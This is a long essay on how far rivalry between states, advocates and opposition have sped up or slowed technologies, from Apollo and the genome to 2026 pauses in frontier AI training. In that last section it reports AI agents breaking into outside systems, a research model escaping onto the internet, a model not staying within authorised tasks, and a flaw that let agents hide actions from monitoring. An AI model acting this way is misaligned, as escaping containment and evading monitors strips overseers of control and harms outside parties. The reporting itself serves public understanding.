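The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October 1957. The United States had announced its own satellite programme in 1955 and launched Explorer 1 less than four months after Sputnik. Rivalry can't have brought the first American satellite forward by much, since the rocket was nearly ready.

NASA's 1959 ten-year plan put a Moon landing some time after 1970, and President Eisenhower refused to pay for one. In May 1961, a few weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy committed the country to a landing before the end of the decade. NASA's budget then grew, in 2021 dollars, from about $7 billion in 1961 to about $51 billion in 1966, when it was 4.4 per cent of federal spending. Kantor and Whalley (2023), in the working-paper version of *Moonshot*, report that NASA's contractors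 employed about 30,000 people in 1960 and 377,000 in 1965.

Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, only a little earlier than the "after 1970" in NASA's plan, but that plan was unfunded. The whole Apollo programme cost roughly $260 billion in 2020 dollars. At its 1961 budget, NASA would have needed more than 35 years to spend that much, even if it had done nothing else. This calculation is crude, because cheaper technology would have shortened the wait. Still, a cautious estimate is that rivalry brought the landing forward by several years, and ten or more is quite possible.

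As with the bomb, Americans were racing partly against an imagined competitor. Soviet leaders didn't formally commit to landing a person on the Moon until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech. The "missile gap" is the clearest example. In the late 1950s some officials forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles by the early 1960s, and politicians including Kennedy accused Eisenhower of letting the country fall behind. In September 1961, after satellites had photographed the launch sites, American intelligence put the number of Soviet launchers at between 10 and 25, which was still too high. The United States was well ahead, but it went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway.

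The missile gap scare is a good example of advocates exaggerating a rival's strength, but it mainly affected how many missiles the United States bought. Engineers had begun designing the missiles before the scare reached its height. In AI terms, the scare affected deployment more than the pace of development.

The United States didn't sustain the effort after winning the race. NASA's share of federal spending had fallen to 1.9 per cent by 1970 and stayed between 0.75 and 1 per cent from 1975 until the end of the century. The last Apollo crew left the Moon in December 1972, and nobody landed there in the next fifty years. Kennedy's decision brought the first landing forward by years but didn't speed up progress afterwards, so the large gain in what people could do on the Moon in 1969 had disappeared by 1990.

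The money also did little for technology in general. Kantor and Whalley used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to define what a space programme needed, then searched American patents from before 1958 to find which industries in which counties already specialised in it. They didn't rely on NASA's choice of contractors because it might have favoured firms that were going to grow anyway. They compared the specialised industries and counties with others from 1947 to 1992. Companies in the specialised industries grew by 35 to 50 per cent, according to the American Economic Association's *Technological spillovers* (2025), but neighbouring industries and counties gained hardly anything, and the growing companies didn't become more productive.

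The published version of *Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) calls the economic effects "only modest". Florida State University (2026) explains that each dollar of spending raised local output by about 30 cents, compared with 60 to 80 cents for government spending in general. The 2023 version put the figure at about $1.60, so the estimate is sensitive to method. Neither version measures time. The closest the economists come is Kantor's remark to the American Economic Association that the programme combined existing ideas and "just sped up the development of those ideas".

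### Two years off the human genome

The Human Genome Project is the clearest of the five cases because it had a schedule, a competitor appeared on a known date, and the project's leaders revised the schedule soon afterwards. The American government formally started the project in 1990, with partners in other countries, and planned to read the complete human DNA sequence by 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, later called Celera, would finish the task in three years for about $300 million. Within days the Wellcome Trust, the charity that paid for much of the British work, sharply increased its funding. That autumn the project's leaders moved their completion date to 2003, and the following spring they brought forward their target for a rough draft. The two sides announced their drafts together in June 2000, and the public project declared its sequence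 finished in April 2003.

Two years is closer to a ceiling than a best guess for how much rivalry with Celera sped up the finished sequence, because some of the gain came from a new automatic sequencing machine. Celera's parent company developed the machine and sold it to the public laboratories too. It is a confounder because it made both Celera and the public project's faster schedule possible. With the machine, the public laboratories would probably have worked faster than planned even if Venter had never started a company.

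The case also separates rivalry from advocacy better than most. In the mid-1990s two of the project's leading scientists, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, argued for producing a slightly less accurate sequence much sooner. They had the expertise and a worked-out plan but no competitor to cite, and their colleagues didn't adopt the plan. After Celera appeared, the project accepted a rough draft first and a finished version later.

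Speed reduced quality somewhat. The "finished" sequence of 2003 still left out about 8 per cent of the genome, mostly repetitive stretches that the machines of the time couldn't read. Another team filled in the gaps only in 2022. The race wasn't the only reason for the gaps, but it did encourage both sides to celebrate a draft.

Hill and Stein (2025) study this trade-off between speed and quality across thousands of smaller races in structural biology in *Race to the Bottom*. They predicted how often other researchers would cite each newly solved protein structure, using details that scientists would have known in advance, such as the type of protein and how many papers others had written about it. Proteins ranked near the top by predicted citations were about 60 per cent more likely to attract competing teams than those near the bottom. Scientists also finished them about two and a half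 months (11 per cent) sooner, but the quality of the structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

These figures compare promising projects with unpromising ones, which differ in other ways too. For example, scientists may be keener to finish promising projects. When Hill and Stein compare projects run by the same senior scientist, the estimated time saved falls to about a month and a half and is no longer statistically significant, although the drop in quality remains clear. The estimate also covers only the time after a team collects its data, so it misses any time that competition saved in getting a project started.

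Two findings make it more likely that competition lowered quality. The link between a protein's promise and poor work was weaker among government-funded groups that cared less about publishing first. In a survey experiment, scientists who were told to imagine more competition expected to work faster and do fewer quality checks. Other teams later improved most of the poor structures, usually by running an entirely new experiment, so some of the time saved at the start was evidently spent later. These improvements have cost an estimated $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion in total since 1971.

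Scientists also overestimate the threat from rivals. iSchools reports that 877 structural biologists put their chance of losing a race at 27 per cent on average, well above the true risk, and overestimated how much losing would hurt them. An earlier paper, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023), found that teams who came second were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish at all. So fear of rivals can hurry people even when no advocate is trying to frighten them.

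### Supersonic airliners

By 1960 jets had raised the speed of airliners from around 500 to around 900 kilometres an hour, and supersonic flight looked like the next step. Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to build Concorde together. The Soviet Union began work on the Tu-144, and Kennedy announced an American supersonic airliner in June 1963, just after Pan American Airways had taken options on Concorde. The Tu-144 first flew on the last day of 1968, two months before Concorde.

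Without the contest, a supersonic airliner would probably have flown years later or not at all, since no manufacturer was prepared to pay for one alone. But the race was only part of the reason Concorde survived. A new British government wanted to cancel it in 1964 but found that the treaty with France had no exit clause. Without that treaty, Britain might well have dropped out regardless of what the Russians were doing.

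The governments paid engineers to build aircraft that could fly, but the aircraft were expensive to run. Concorde burned a great deal of fuel to carry about 100 people. Only 14 Concordes entered airline service, starting in 1976, and the last flew in 2003. The Tu-144 made 55 passenger flights over about seven months. Airliners today are no faster than the jets of 1960, so the race made the first supersonic airliner fly sooner but didn't bring lasting supersonic travel any closer.

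Congress ended funding for the American supersonic airliner in March 1971, after supporters had warned that the country would lose its lead in aviation. The Europeans didn't turn their lead in supersonic airliners into control of the market, and Boeing went on selling most of the world's large airliners. Dropping out of a race does little harm if the prize turns out not to be worth much, though members of Congress couldn't be certain of the prize's value in 1971.

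### The last time a rival was about to win AI

In 1982 Japan's trade ministry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason and converse in ordinary language. It cost about $400 million. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned Americans in a 1983 book that Japan could take the lead in AI and, with it, the computer industry. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Strategic Computing Initiative the same year and spent about $1 billion on it over the following decade. Its planned products included a self-driving vehicle and an AI assistant for fighter pilots. Britain and the European Community also started programmes.

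DARPA's managers had wanted a larger computing programme for their own reasons, and Japan's plan helped them win support for it. Rivalry, as advocates interpreted it, therefore raised spending on AI, but the promised machines didn't arrive. Japan's project ended in 1992 with specialised computers that few people wanted to buy, and DARPA had cut back its more ambitious AI goals before its programme finished. Both had relied heavily on programming computers with explicit rules and facts, an approach that never scaled up to handling ordinary language or driving on a busy road.

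More money for the methods that eventually worked would not have been enough either. The Cray-2, the fastest computer of 1985, could do at most about 1.9 billion calculations a second. OpenAI needed about 3 × 10²³ calculations to train GPT-3, which would have taken around five million years on one Cray-2, or five thousand years on a thousand of them.

Some of the money was well spent. DARPA's programme supported parallel computing, speech recognition and early self-driving vehicles, and trained people who continued in those fields. That may have brought some later progress forward, but nobody has shown by how much. But the disappointment also contributed to the AI winter of the late 1980s, when investors and governments lost interest. The net effect on AI's later progress could be slightly positive or slightly negative.

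### More research is not the same as earlier results

Famous races are a poor basis for estimating the typical effect of rivalry. Economists have used rivalry between states to measure the effects of larger research budgets across many projects, including forgotten ones.

The most impressive results concern the Second World War. In *America, Jump-Started*, Gross and Sampat (2023) collected all 2,254 contracts of the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency Bush ran. The agency spent more than $9 billion in 2022 dollars on radar, medicines, atomic research and many other projects. Gross and Sampat grouped patents by county and technology, measured the agency's share of each group's patents in the 1940s, and followed the groups from 1930 to 1970. Before 1940, patenting had grown no differently in the groups that later received more support. Afterwards, a doubling of the agency's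 share was associated with 20 per cent more patents by 1960 and 30 per cent more by 1970.

The gains continued after the agency closed at the end of the war, and Gross and Sampat find that they didn't depend on further government money. Firms and inventors moved to places where wartime research had been concentrated, and they built on one another's work. Some of these gains may have been offset by losses in the counties that inventors left, but American patenting in the same technologies also grew faster than foreign patenting after the war. Rivalry and a large budget don't guarantee such lasting gains, since Apollo had both and didn't produce them.

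Having 30 per cent more patents in 1970 doesn't show that any particular invention arrived sooner, or by how many years. Gross and Sampat quote a much bolder claim from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which said in 1946 that five years of wartime work had advanced radar by 25 years. That would be a gain of 20 years, but the institute had hosted the main radar laboratory, so it wasn't a neutral judge.

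In *The intellectual spoils of war*, Van Reenen, Steinwender and Moretti (2023) use data on industries in rich countries and on French firms to test whether government research funding replaces private funding or attracts more of it. Because governments may choose to support industries that are already promising, the study uses changes in research funding predicted from defence spending, which mostly follows military needs. They find that a 10 per cent increase in government funding leads to 5 to 6 per cent more private research spending, and that the extra private research raises productivity.

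As a hypothetical example, if a government spends $100 million on research in an industry and companies spend $300 million, an extra $10 million from the government would bring in another $15 million to $18 million from the companies. Van Reenen and colleagues also find that private research in the same industry rises in other countries. Even without espionage, a government that spends more to beat a rival may therefore help to speed up the rival's research.

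Of these four studies, only Hill and Stein's measures time, and it covers part of a project's life in one field. The other three measure what people produced or spent. They are good evidence that rivalry between states can increase research, and that the increase can have lasting effects, but they don't support any particular estimate of how many months earlier a technology arrived.

### When money buys time

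Rivalry seems to have saved the most time where the main scientific problems were close to solved and lack of money was the main obstacle. The table compares the five cases. Its figures for time saved are rough judgements, not measurements.

| Case | Had scientists solved the main problems? | Was money the main obstacle? | Likely time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Mostly, by 1941 | Yes, once officials believed in it | Several years |
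| Moon landing | Mostly | Yes | Several years, possibly more than ten |
| Human genome | Yes | Partly, though better machines also helped | Up to two years |
| Supersonic airliner | Yes for flight, no for cheap flight | Only for getting it built | Years for a first flight, none for lasting service |
| Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing | No | No | None visible towards the promised machines |

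A simple model explains the pattern. Suppose a technology needs S more years of scientific progress that money can't hurry, and B years of building and testing that can happen meanwhile. It will be ready after

max(S, B)

years, the longer of the two. If S is 3 and B is 15, tripling the budget might cut B to 5 and save ten years. If S is 20 and B is 15, tripling the budget saves nothing. In the first example, even an unlimited budget could save only another two years.

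The model is too strict, since money also pays for scientists, and S shrinks somewhat when more of them work on a problem. One wartime example suggests that the model is still partly right. Gross and Sampat mention that Bush's agency supported both the mass production of natural penicillin and attempts to make the drug synthetically. Both efforts had the same sponsor and were meant to fill the same need, but producers learned to grow the mould in large tanks in time for the war, while chemists achieved a practical synthesis only in the 1950s.

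Judging whether the science was ready by whether the project succeeded risks circular reasoning. At the time, Bush doubted the bomb, which worked, and plenty of experts believed in the Fifth Generation, which failed. The pattern would be more useful if people could have recognised readiness in advance. The MAUD Committee had a calculation of the critical mass, and the genome scientists had already sequenced smaller organisms with the same basic methods. The Fifth Generation's planners had no comparable evidence that their approach would work on a larger scale. This gives some reason to think contemporaries could have told the difference, but it is much easier to see now.

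On this test, AI since 2020 looks more like the genome than the Fifth Generation, because developers can use scaling laws to estimate how well a larger model will perform before they pay to train it. Rivalry that brings in more money could therefore save considerable time. But the AI companies already had a great deal of money and close competitors, so another billion dollars or another rival would save less time than Celera did.

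### Rivals without advocates, and advocates without rivals

The five cases suggest that advocates can matter even when a rival exists. Americans feared a German bomb from 1939 to 1941 but spent very little on building their own. But the cases don't suggest that advocates can do much with enthusiasm alone. Oliphant brought a specific estimate to a handful of officials who could act on it, while their country was preparing for war. Most accelerationist writing is closer to Einstein's letter, but it isn't addressed to one person who could start a programme, as his letter was.

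Once Celera entered the genome race, advocacy added little to the pressure on the public laboratories. They could see that a competitor had sequencing machines, money and a target date, and they responded within months. Frontier AI companies are in much the same position. They can test each other's products on the day of release, so they don't need accelerationist arguments to know that they might fall behind.

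Advocates have more influence when people can't easily see what a rival is doing. That was true of German physics, Soviet missiles and Japanese computers. All three turned out to be less threatening than the warnings suggested, but the warnings still affected funding. A historian can credit advocates with the part of the effort that came from the exaggeration, if officials wouldn't have made the same mistake on their own. With the missile gap, some of the inflated figures came from the government's own intelligence estimates, so the politicians who repeated them were only partly responsible for their effects.

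Rivalry can also slow a technology down. Grace notes that Szilard and his colleagues arranged for physicists to withhold results that might help Germany. Szilard, who also lobbied for a faster American bomb, was trying to delay a German one. Such secrecy can also slow the wider field, because researchers on the same side may repeat each other's work.

This evidence leans towards races that ended in something spectacular, because people tend to remember those. A fairer sample would include more races like the one to build a nuclear-powered bomber. The United States started working on one in 1946. In December 1958, the magazine *Aviation Week* wrongly reported that the Soviet Union was already flying its own, and supporters of the American project used the report to argue for more money. Kennedy cancelled the project in 1961, after it had spent about $1 billion without making a nuclear-powered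 flight.

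## How much has opposition slowed technologies, AI included?

Kennedy cancelled the nuclear-powered bomber because it was expensive and unlikely to become useful. People have also held back technologies that worked, because they thought them dangerous or wrong. If campaigners can slow a useful technology, its pace depends partly on persuasion, and campaigners for speed may also be able to influence that pace.

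That inference has limits, because stopping a project is often easier than speeding it up. Suppose a power station needs ten things, such as a site, a licence and a loan, and has a 95 per cent chance of getting each. Its chance of getting all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. If opponents cut one of those chances to 50 per cent, the total falls to 32 per cent, whereas supporters who make one of them certain raise it only to 63 per cent. Supporters can achieve more if one requirement is the main obstacle and they remove it.

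The legal default also affects how much opposition can slow a technology. A company can't build a nuclear reactor without a licence, so its opponents win if regulators do nothing. An American AI company needs no licence to train a model, so its opponents have to get a law passed, and accelerationists only have to block it.

### Geoengineering and deliberate infection

Researchers on AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* look for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. One of them, Jeffrey Heninger, studied geoengineering, human challenge trials and nuclear power. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by a colleague, draws lessons from his work.

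Geoengineering here means cooling the planet, for example by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that it could prevent $1 trillion to $10 trillion of damage a year at a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion, so expense can't be the obstacle. Climate scientists and activist groups have effectively prevented even small-scale research, partly because nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, though showing that would require experiments.

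Governments also have less dramatic reasons to hold back. The particles would cool the planet within months or years, so a government can wait until warming does more damage. That explains why nobody has deployed the technology, but not why there has been so little research.

Geoengineering also provides some evidence that one advocate can speed up a field. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on discussing it, the number of geoengineering papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. There had been few papers before, and publishing research is far from deploying the technology. But the main obstacle here was a social norm, which a respected insider could weaken.

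In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or treatment, which can be quicker than waiting for people to catch the disease. AI Impacts thinks such trials might have got covid vaccines to the public over a month sooner, which could have prevented many thousands of deaths and been worth billions to trillions of dollars. Nobody ran one for a covid vaccine until regulators had approved several vaccines tested by other methods. The resistance came from medical ethics, which review boards enforce. Cost is again a poor explanation, since drug companies already spend billions of dollars a year on ordinary trials.

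The one-month estimate is less certain than the existence of resistance, because researchers would first have had to prepare a suitable dose of the virus, and manufacturing capacity also limited how quickly people got vaccinated.

AI Impacts' larger doubt about all its cases is that the people who could have used the technology might not have gained much from it. Pfizer wouldn't have earned trillions of dollars by finishing its vaccine a month earlier, because most of the benefit would have gone to other people. The gain for any one company or government may have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. AI companies can charge their customers directly, so they probably have more to lose by holding back.

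### Nuclear power: protest or price?

Nuclear power is the hardest of the three cases to interpret, because protest and high costs both worked against it. AI Impacts estimates that restrictions have cost some countries tens of billions of dollars a year and led to thousands of deaths, and says that safety oversight made American plants ten times as expensive to build. Public outcry was a major reason for that oversight. Regulators also had their own reason to be cautious, since people blame them when something they approve goes wrong but rarely credit them when it goes well.

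On this account, opposition also slowed the technology's development. At first, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a roughly constant fraction, because builders were learning from experience. If that fraction is r, the cost after d doublings is

C₀ × (1 − r)ᵈ,

where C₀ is the starting cost. With r at 20 per cent, three doublings cut the cost to 51 per cent of its starting level, and one doubling cuts it to 80 per cent. An industry that opponents stop after one doubling would therefore still be paying over half as much again for each plant as one that had gone on to three. AI Impacts thinks American builders lost this kind of learning from about 1970.

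The rival explanation is that nuclear power was becoming a bad investment anyway. After the 1973 oil crisis, American electricity demand grew more slowly and interest rates rose. Utilities had cancelled dozens of planned reactors before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The energy economist Arnulf Grubler showed in 2010 that construction costs also rose in France, although the French state strongly supported nuclear power and built standard designs. A 2020 study by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that the cost of American containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules accounted for only part of the increase. These findings make it hard to believe that safety oversight alone multiplied costs by ten.

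But protest can itself raise the price of a plant. If a utility has borrowed at 10 per cent a year to build one, a lawsuit that delays its opening by a year adds about 10 per cent to the cost. An analyst who compared only equally expensive plants would miss this effect.

Finished reactors are a better test of whether opposition can stop a technology, because their owners have already paid to build them. Austria completed a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf, but voters narrowly refused to let it open in 1978. Italy closed its working reactors after a referendum in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster. Germany shut its last three in 2023. High construction costs can't explain those decisions, so opposition can stop a valuable technology that works. In the United States, costs and weak demand would probably have ended the reactor-building boom even without much protest, though protesters may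 have made it harder to revive.

Italy's vote against nuclear power didn't stop the technology elsewhere, as neighbouring France went on running dozens of reactors. A reactor is also much easier to recognise than an AI training run, as AI Impacts points out.

### From a letter to a pause

The first large campaign to stop AI training began on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It urged governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning.

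No leading laboratory announced a pause. Google said in May that it was training its Gemini model, and Musk announced xAI in July. Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, but he criticised the letter and didn't present this as a response to it. Rival companies then spent most of a year trying to match GPT-4, so someone who looked only at the best released models might have concluded that the laboratories had paused.

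*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement that AI company employees published in July 2026, made a more modest request. Its 1,171 signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted governments and companies to have the option of slowing down, but didn't ask for an immediate pause. They were also much more directly involved in developing AI than most signatories of the 2023 letter, and included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

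The statement says that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Over the following months, two of them slowed down alone anyway, at least briefly.

| What stopped or slipped | For how long | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| Some of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, August | Two weeks | Its agents broke into Hugging Face in July |
| Anthropic's higher-risk training environments, August | Several weeks | Its own models had attacked outside systems during tests |
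| OpenAI's reinforcement learning and internal use of its most capable models, September | 11 days | A research model got onto the internet |
| Release of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Shelved | In tests, it didn't reliably stay within its authorised tasks |
| Pretraining of Anthropic's next model, November | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

OpenAI described its August pause in *Path to Astra* (2026). It paused reinforcement learning meant to prepare the latest models for release, and also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic disclosed its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, and Reuters relayed the report.

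Siegler (2026) wrote in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that the frontier seemed "sort of paused" by mid-August. He compared the mood to a motor race under a caution flag, when officials make everyone slow down together, but added that the companies had made no formal agreement.

In September, Amodei gave the clearest target for a slowdown, writing that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time to make their systems safer. If reaching those levels would otherwise take two years, one extra year would mean cutting the pace by a third, and two would mean halving it.

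Trump objected, saying the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and promising never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported in late September. Well before the pauses, in June 2025, Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, told reporters in Paris that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said about AI. Neither man could stop a company from delaying its own model. Trump's opposition is a more serious obstacle to a coordinated slowdown, because Amodei's plan needs government help, including waivers from antitrust law. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected for a reason other than wanting speed. The Times of Israel quotes him opposing limits set by a few powerful companies in one country.

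OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, two days after Trump's promise, but the company attributes the timing to security repairs. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, while insisting that building smarter AI is imperative. Brockman had helped found the super PAC that campaigns against strict AI laws. Altman wrote the same day that he loves technological acceleration "but I love people more", according to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*. The proposal wouldn't necessarily slow AI development today, because it concerns systems beyond some future threshold.

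Both companies also kept releasing frontier models. The Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол* points out that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the month it had planned to start pretraining its next model.

### Incidents or advocates?

OpenAI's training pauses look like responses to security failures. The Insider's Russian-language article *OpenAI возобновила обучение самых мощных ИИ-моделей, отключив их от интернета* describes the September pause as the second in three months and says the first followed the Hugging Face attack. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the September pause began after an agent in a supposedly internet-free environment reached an outside chatbot.

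The way that pause ended also suggests that it was a response to a security problem rather than to opposition. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments, and they found weaknesses in almost every service that still had an outside connection. The company fixed the faults and resumed training 11 days after it had stopped, as The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports. A software patch would hardly satisfy people who want AI to progress more slowly, and even a company that had never heard of AI safety might switch off a system that kept escaping.

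OpenAI has since decided to train its frontier models without internet access until it has better safeguards. That could eventually delay progress more than the pause did. If it slowed progress by 2 per cent, the delay would be about 11 days over 18 months.

Advocates may still have influenced how the companies responded. AI Impacts notes that opponents of nuclear power often cite the Fukushima disaster, and that opponents of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. It can't tell how much these events changed people's minds and how much they gave existing opponents a memorable example. The same uncertainty applies to the Hugging Face attack. Organisations including METR and Redwood Research were already prepared to investigate such failures. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026)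 reports that their pilot review found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring. Without people who had worried about AI for years, outsiders would probably have found out less, and OpenAI might have resumed training sooner.

Anthropic's six-week delay is more likely to have resulted from advocacy. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, contrasts it with OpenAI's response to an escape. Amodei says Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had. But he had given the Hugging Face attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down, so the decision was partly a response to an incident. Better protection for its models would also guard Anthropic's trade secrets. And the company had reasons to look responsible, with a stock-market listing on 19 November and a Democratic Congress about to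 take office. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) calls the timing sensitive, since Amodei published his essay about the delay 11 days after the listing.

Early researchers on recombinant DNA, whom Grace lists among people who slowed a valuable technology, persuaded one another to stop before an accident. In 1974 they called for a halt to certain experiments that combined genes from different organisms, and they lifted most of it after agreeing on safety rules at Asilomar, California, in 1975. Most of them depended on public grants and had no customers waiting, so stopping was easier for them than it is for an AI company.

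### Would a pause show up in the data?

The Epoch Capabilities Index has recently risen by about 15 points a year. If a two-week pause stopped all progress, it would cost

15 × 2/52 ≈ 0.6 points.

Epoch AI's revisions can be nearly that large. It listed OpenAI's o1 at 142.3 in one table and 142.7 in a later one, although the model hadn't changed. If two models' scores each have an independent error of 0.4, the typical error in the gap between them is √(0.4² + 0.4²), which is also about 0.6. One revision is little evidence of how large the error usually is, but a two-week pause would be very hard to detect.

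Even 0.6 is too high an estimate for August, because OpenAI stopped only part of its training and other companies carried on. The 11-day pause in September would have reduced progress by at most 0.5 points. METR's measurements at Anthropic include the weeks when the company had paused some of its training environments, yet they show that progress over the year was nearly twice as fast as before.

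Anthropic's six-week delay would amount to about 1.7 points, which is easier to distinguish from errors in the index. But companies release models at irregular intervals. If a company usually takes three to five months, a model that arrives after five might have been delayed by six weeks or might just have taken longer than usual. Anthropic is also continuing smaller-scale research during the delay, which UA.News says will make up for some of the lost time. Since the run won't start until January 2027 at the earliest, its effect on released models can't appear in any data yet.

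The effect of Anthropic's planned 14-day wait before using a new model in its research is even harder to detect. If the new model would make that research 10 per cent faster than the old one does, Anthropic loses about a day and a half of progress by waiting.

If a company shelved a model but kept improving its systems in private, a public index would miss the model and show slower progress than the company was making. OpenAI had measured GPT-6.2 and a newer internal model by 22 November, so shelving GPT-6.1 Astra evidently hadn't stopped work on its successors.

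In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the company's scores for perplexity, the measure it has proposed for pacing. Lower scores are better. The score fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, and reached about 0.76 for a model that produced groundbreaking mathematics.

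Perplexity would be a poor way to detect OpenAI's pauses, because it measures pretraining and the pauses affected reinforcement learning. It would suit Anthropic's delay better. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi reads the graph as showing that the score hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved steeply in 2026. Judged by that score, OpenAI would seem to have paused while its models were improving quickly through reasoning, and to have sped up in the year it actually paused. The company attributes the steep improvement mainly to long-term research and investment in computing power. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly a measurement error, and OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text.

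Amodei's extra year or two would amount to 15 to 30 points, an unmistakable difference. Even one year would require nearly nine six-week delays, and all the leading companies would have to observe them. China might then catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers six to seven months behind the Americans, but estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. So if every American company stopped for three months, Chinese developers would probably still be behind, and progress at the frontier would be delayed by the full three months. If the American companies stopped for a year, Chinese developers could take the lead, though they would have fewer new American ideas to copy.

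## How many months could accelerationism account for?

Anthropic had planned to start its next pretraining run in November, so it can say that the run is at least six weeks late. Nobody has a schedule for a world without accelerationists, so estimating how many months they gained requires assuming some of the numbers. The calculations here use published growth rates where they exist and guesses elsewhere, so they give a range of possibilities rather than a measurement.

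### What 10 per cent more compute buys

Suppose an input to AI grows g-fold every year, and advocacy makes it k times as large as it would have been, without changing how fast it grows afterwards. This one-time gain is a level shift. Without the advocacy, the input would still have reached the same size, but only after growing by a further factor of k. It grows by a factor of gᵗ in t years, so the wait ends when gᵗ = k. The time gained, in years, is therefore

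ln(k) / ln(g),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Training compute has been growing four- to fivefold a year. At fivefold growth, 10 per cent more compute equals about 22 days of growth, and a doubling equals about 5 months. At fourfold growth, the figures are 25 days and 6 months.

A big increase in compute saves so little time because compute is already growing so fast. In an industry whose main input grew by 10 per cent a year, an extra 10 per cent would save a year. The lead would shrink if investors bought more chips for only one year and then went back to what they would have spent anyway, because those chips would become a smaller part of the total.

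Advocacy might instead raise the growth rate, for example by making every year's data centres easier to approve. If yearly growth rises from g₀-fold to g₁-fold, the time gained after t years is

t × (ln(g₁) / ln(g₀) − 1).

If compute grew 5.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, it would be 22 days ahead after one year, about 2 months ahead after three years and 3.5 months ahead after five. This is a demanding assumption, because after three years companies would be using a third more compute than they otherwise would have.

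### When compute growth slows

Both formulas treat compute as if it were the only source of progress. Progress also comes from better methods, which researchers need compute to find. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) modelled both compute's direct contribution and its role in finding better methods in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They argue that because compute and METR's time horizon both grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, their growth rates are proportional. If compute growth halved, from fivefold a year to about 2.2-fold, growth in the time horizon would halve too. If researchers' labour is counted as a separate input, growth in the time horizon would fall by about 45 per cent instead.

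They then applied the model to OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. In this projection, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. AI that succeeds 80 per cent of the time is delayed by seven years, because it is further from being achieved when the slowdown begins.

To test part of the model, Whitfill and colleagues compared larger and smaller versions of two openly available model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developers had used much the same methods with different amounts of compute. The time horizon rose fairly steadily with compute but levelled off a little at the highest amounts, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive. If returns to compute do diminish, the delays become longer.

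The model also indicates how far off the simple formula could be. If more compute eventually brings proportionately better methods, 10 per cent more compute still gains 22 days. With the model's figures for the role of research staff, the gain is about 19 days. If methods would have improved just as fast anyway, the gain is only about 12 days. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms improve 3.5-fold a year, so in this last case effective compute grows 5 × 3.5 = 17.5-fold a year, and 17.5 replaces 5 in the formula. Their estimate is very uncertain, and its 95 per cent confidence interval would put this gain between 7 and 15 days.

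METR's later findings at Anthropic cast doubt on this model. The company's pace nearly doubled although its compute grew no faster than before. Whitfill and colleagues had assumed that compute, rather than labour by people or AI, limited research, and they warned that the model would fail if that stopped being true. When more of the progress comes from sources other than compute, a given amount of compute accounts for less time. At 1.9 times the old pace, the 22 days become about 11.

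Running the formula backwards shows how much compute advocates would have to be responsible for.

| Time gained | Share of actual training compute due to advocacy, if compute also improves methods | Share needed if methods improve just as fast anyway |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 13% | 21% |
| 3 months | 33% | 51% |
| 6 months | 55% | 76% |
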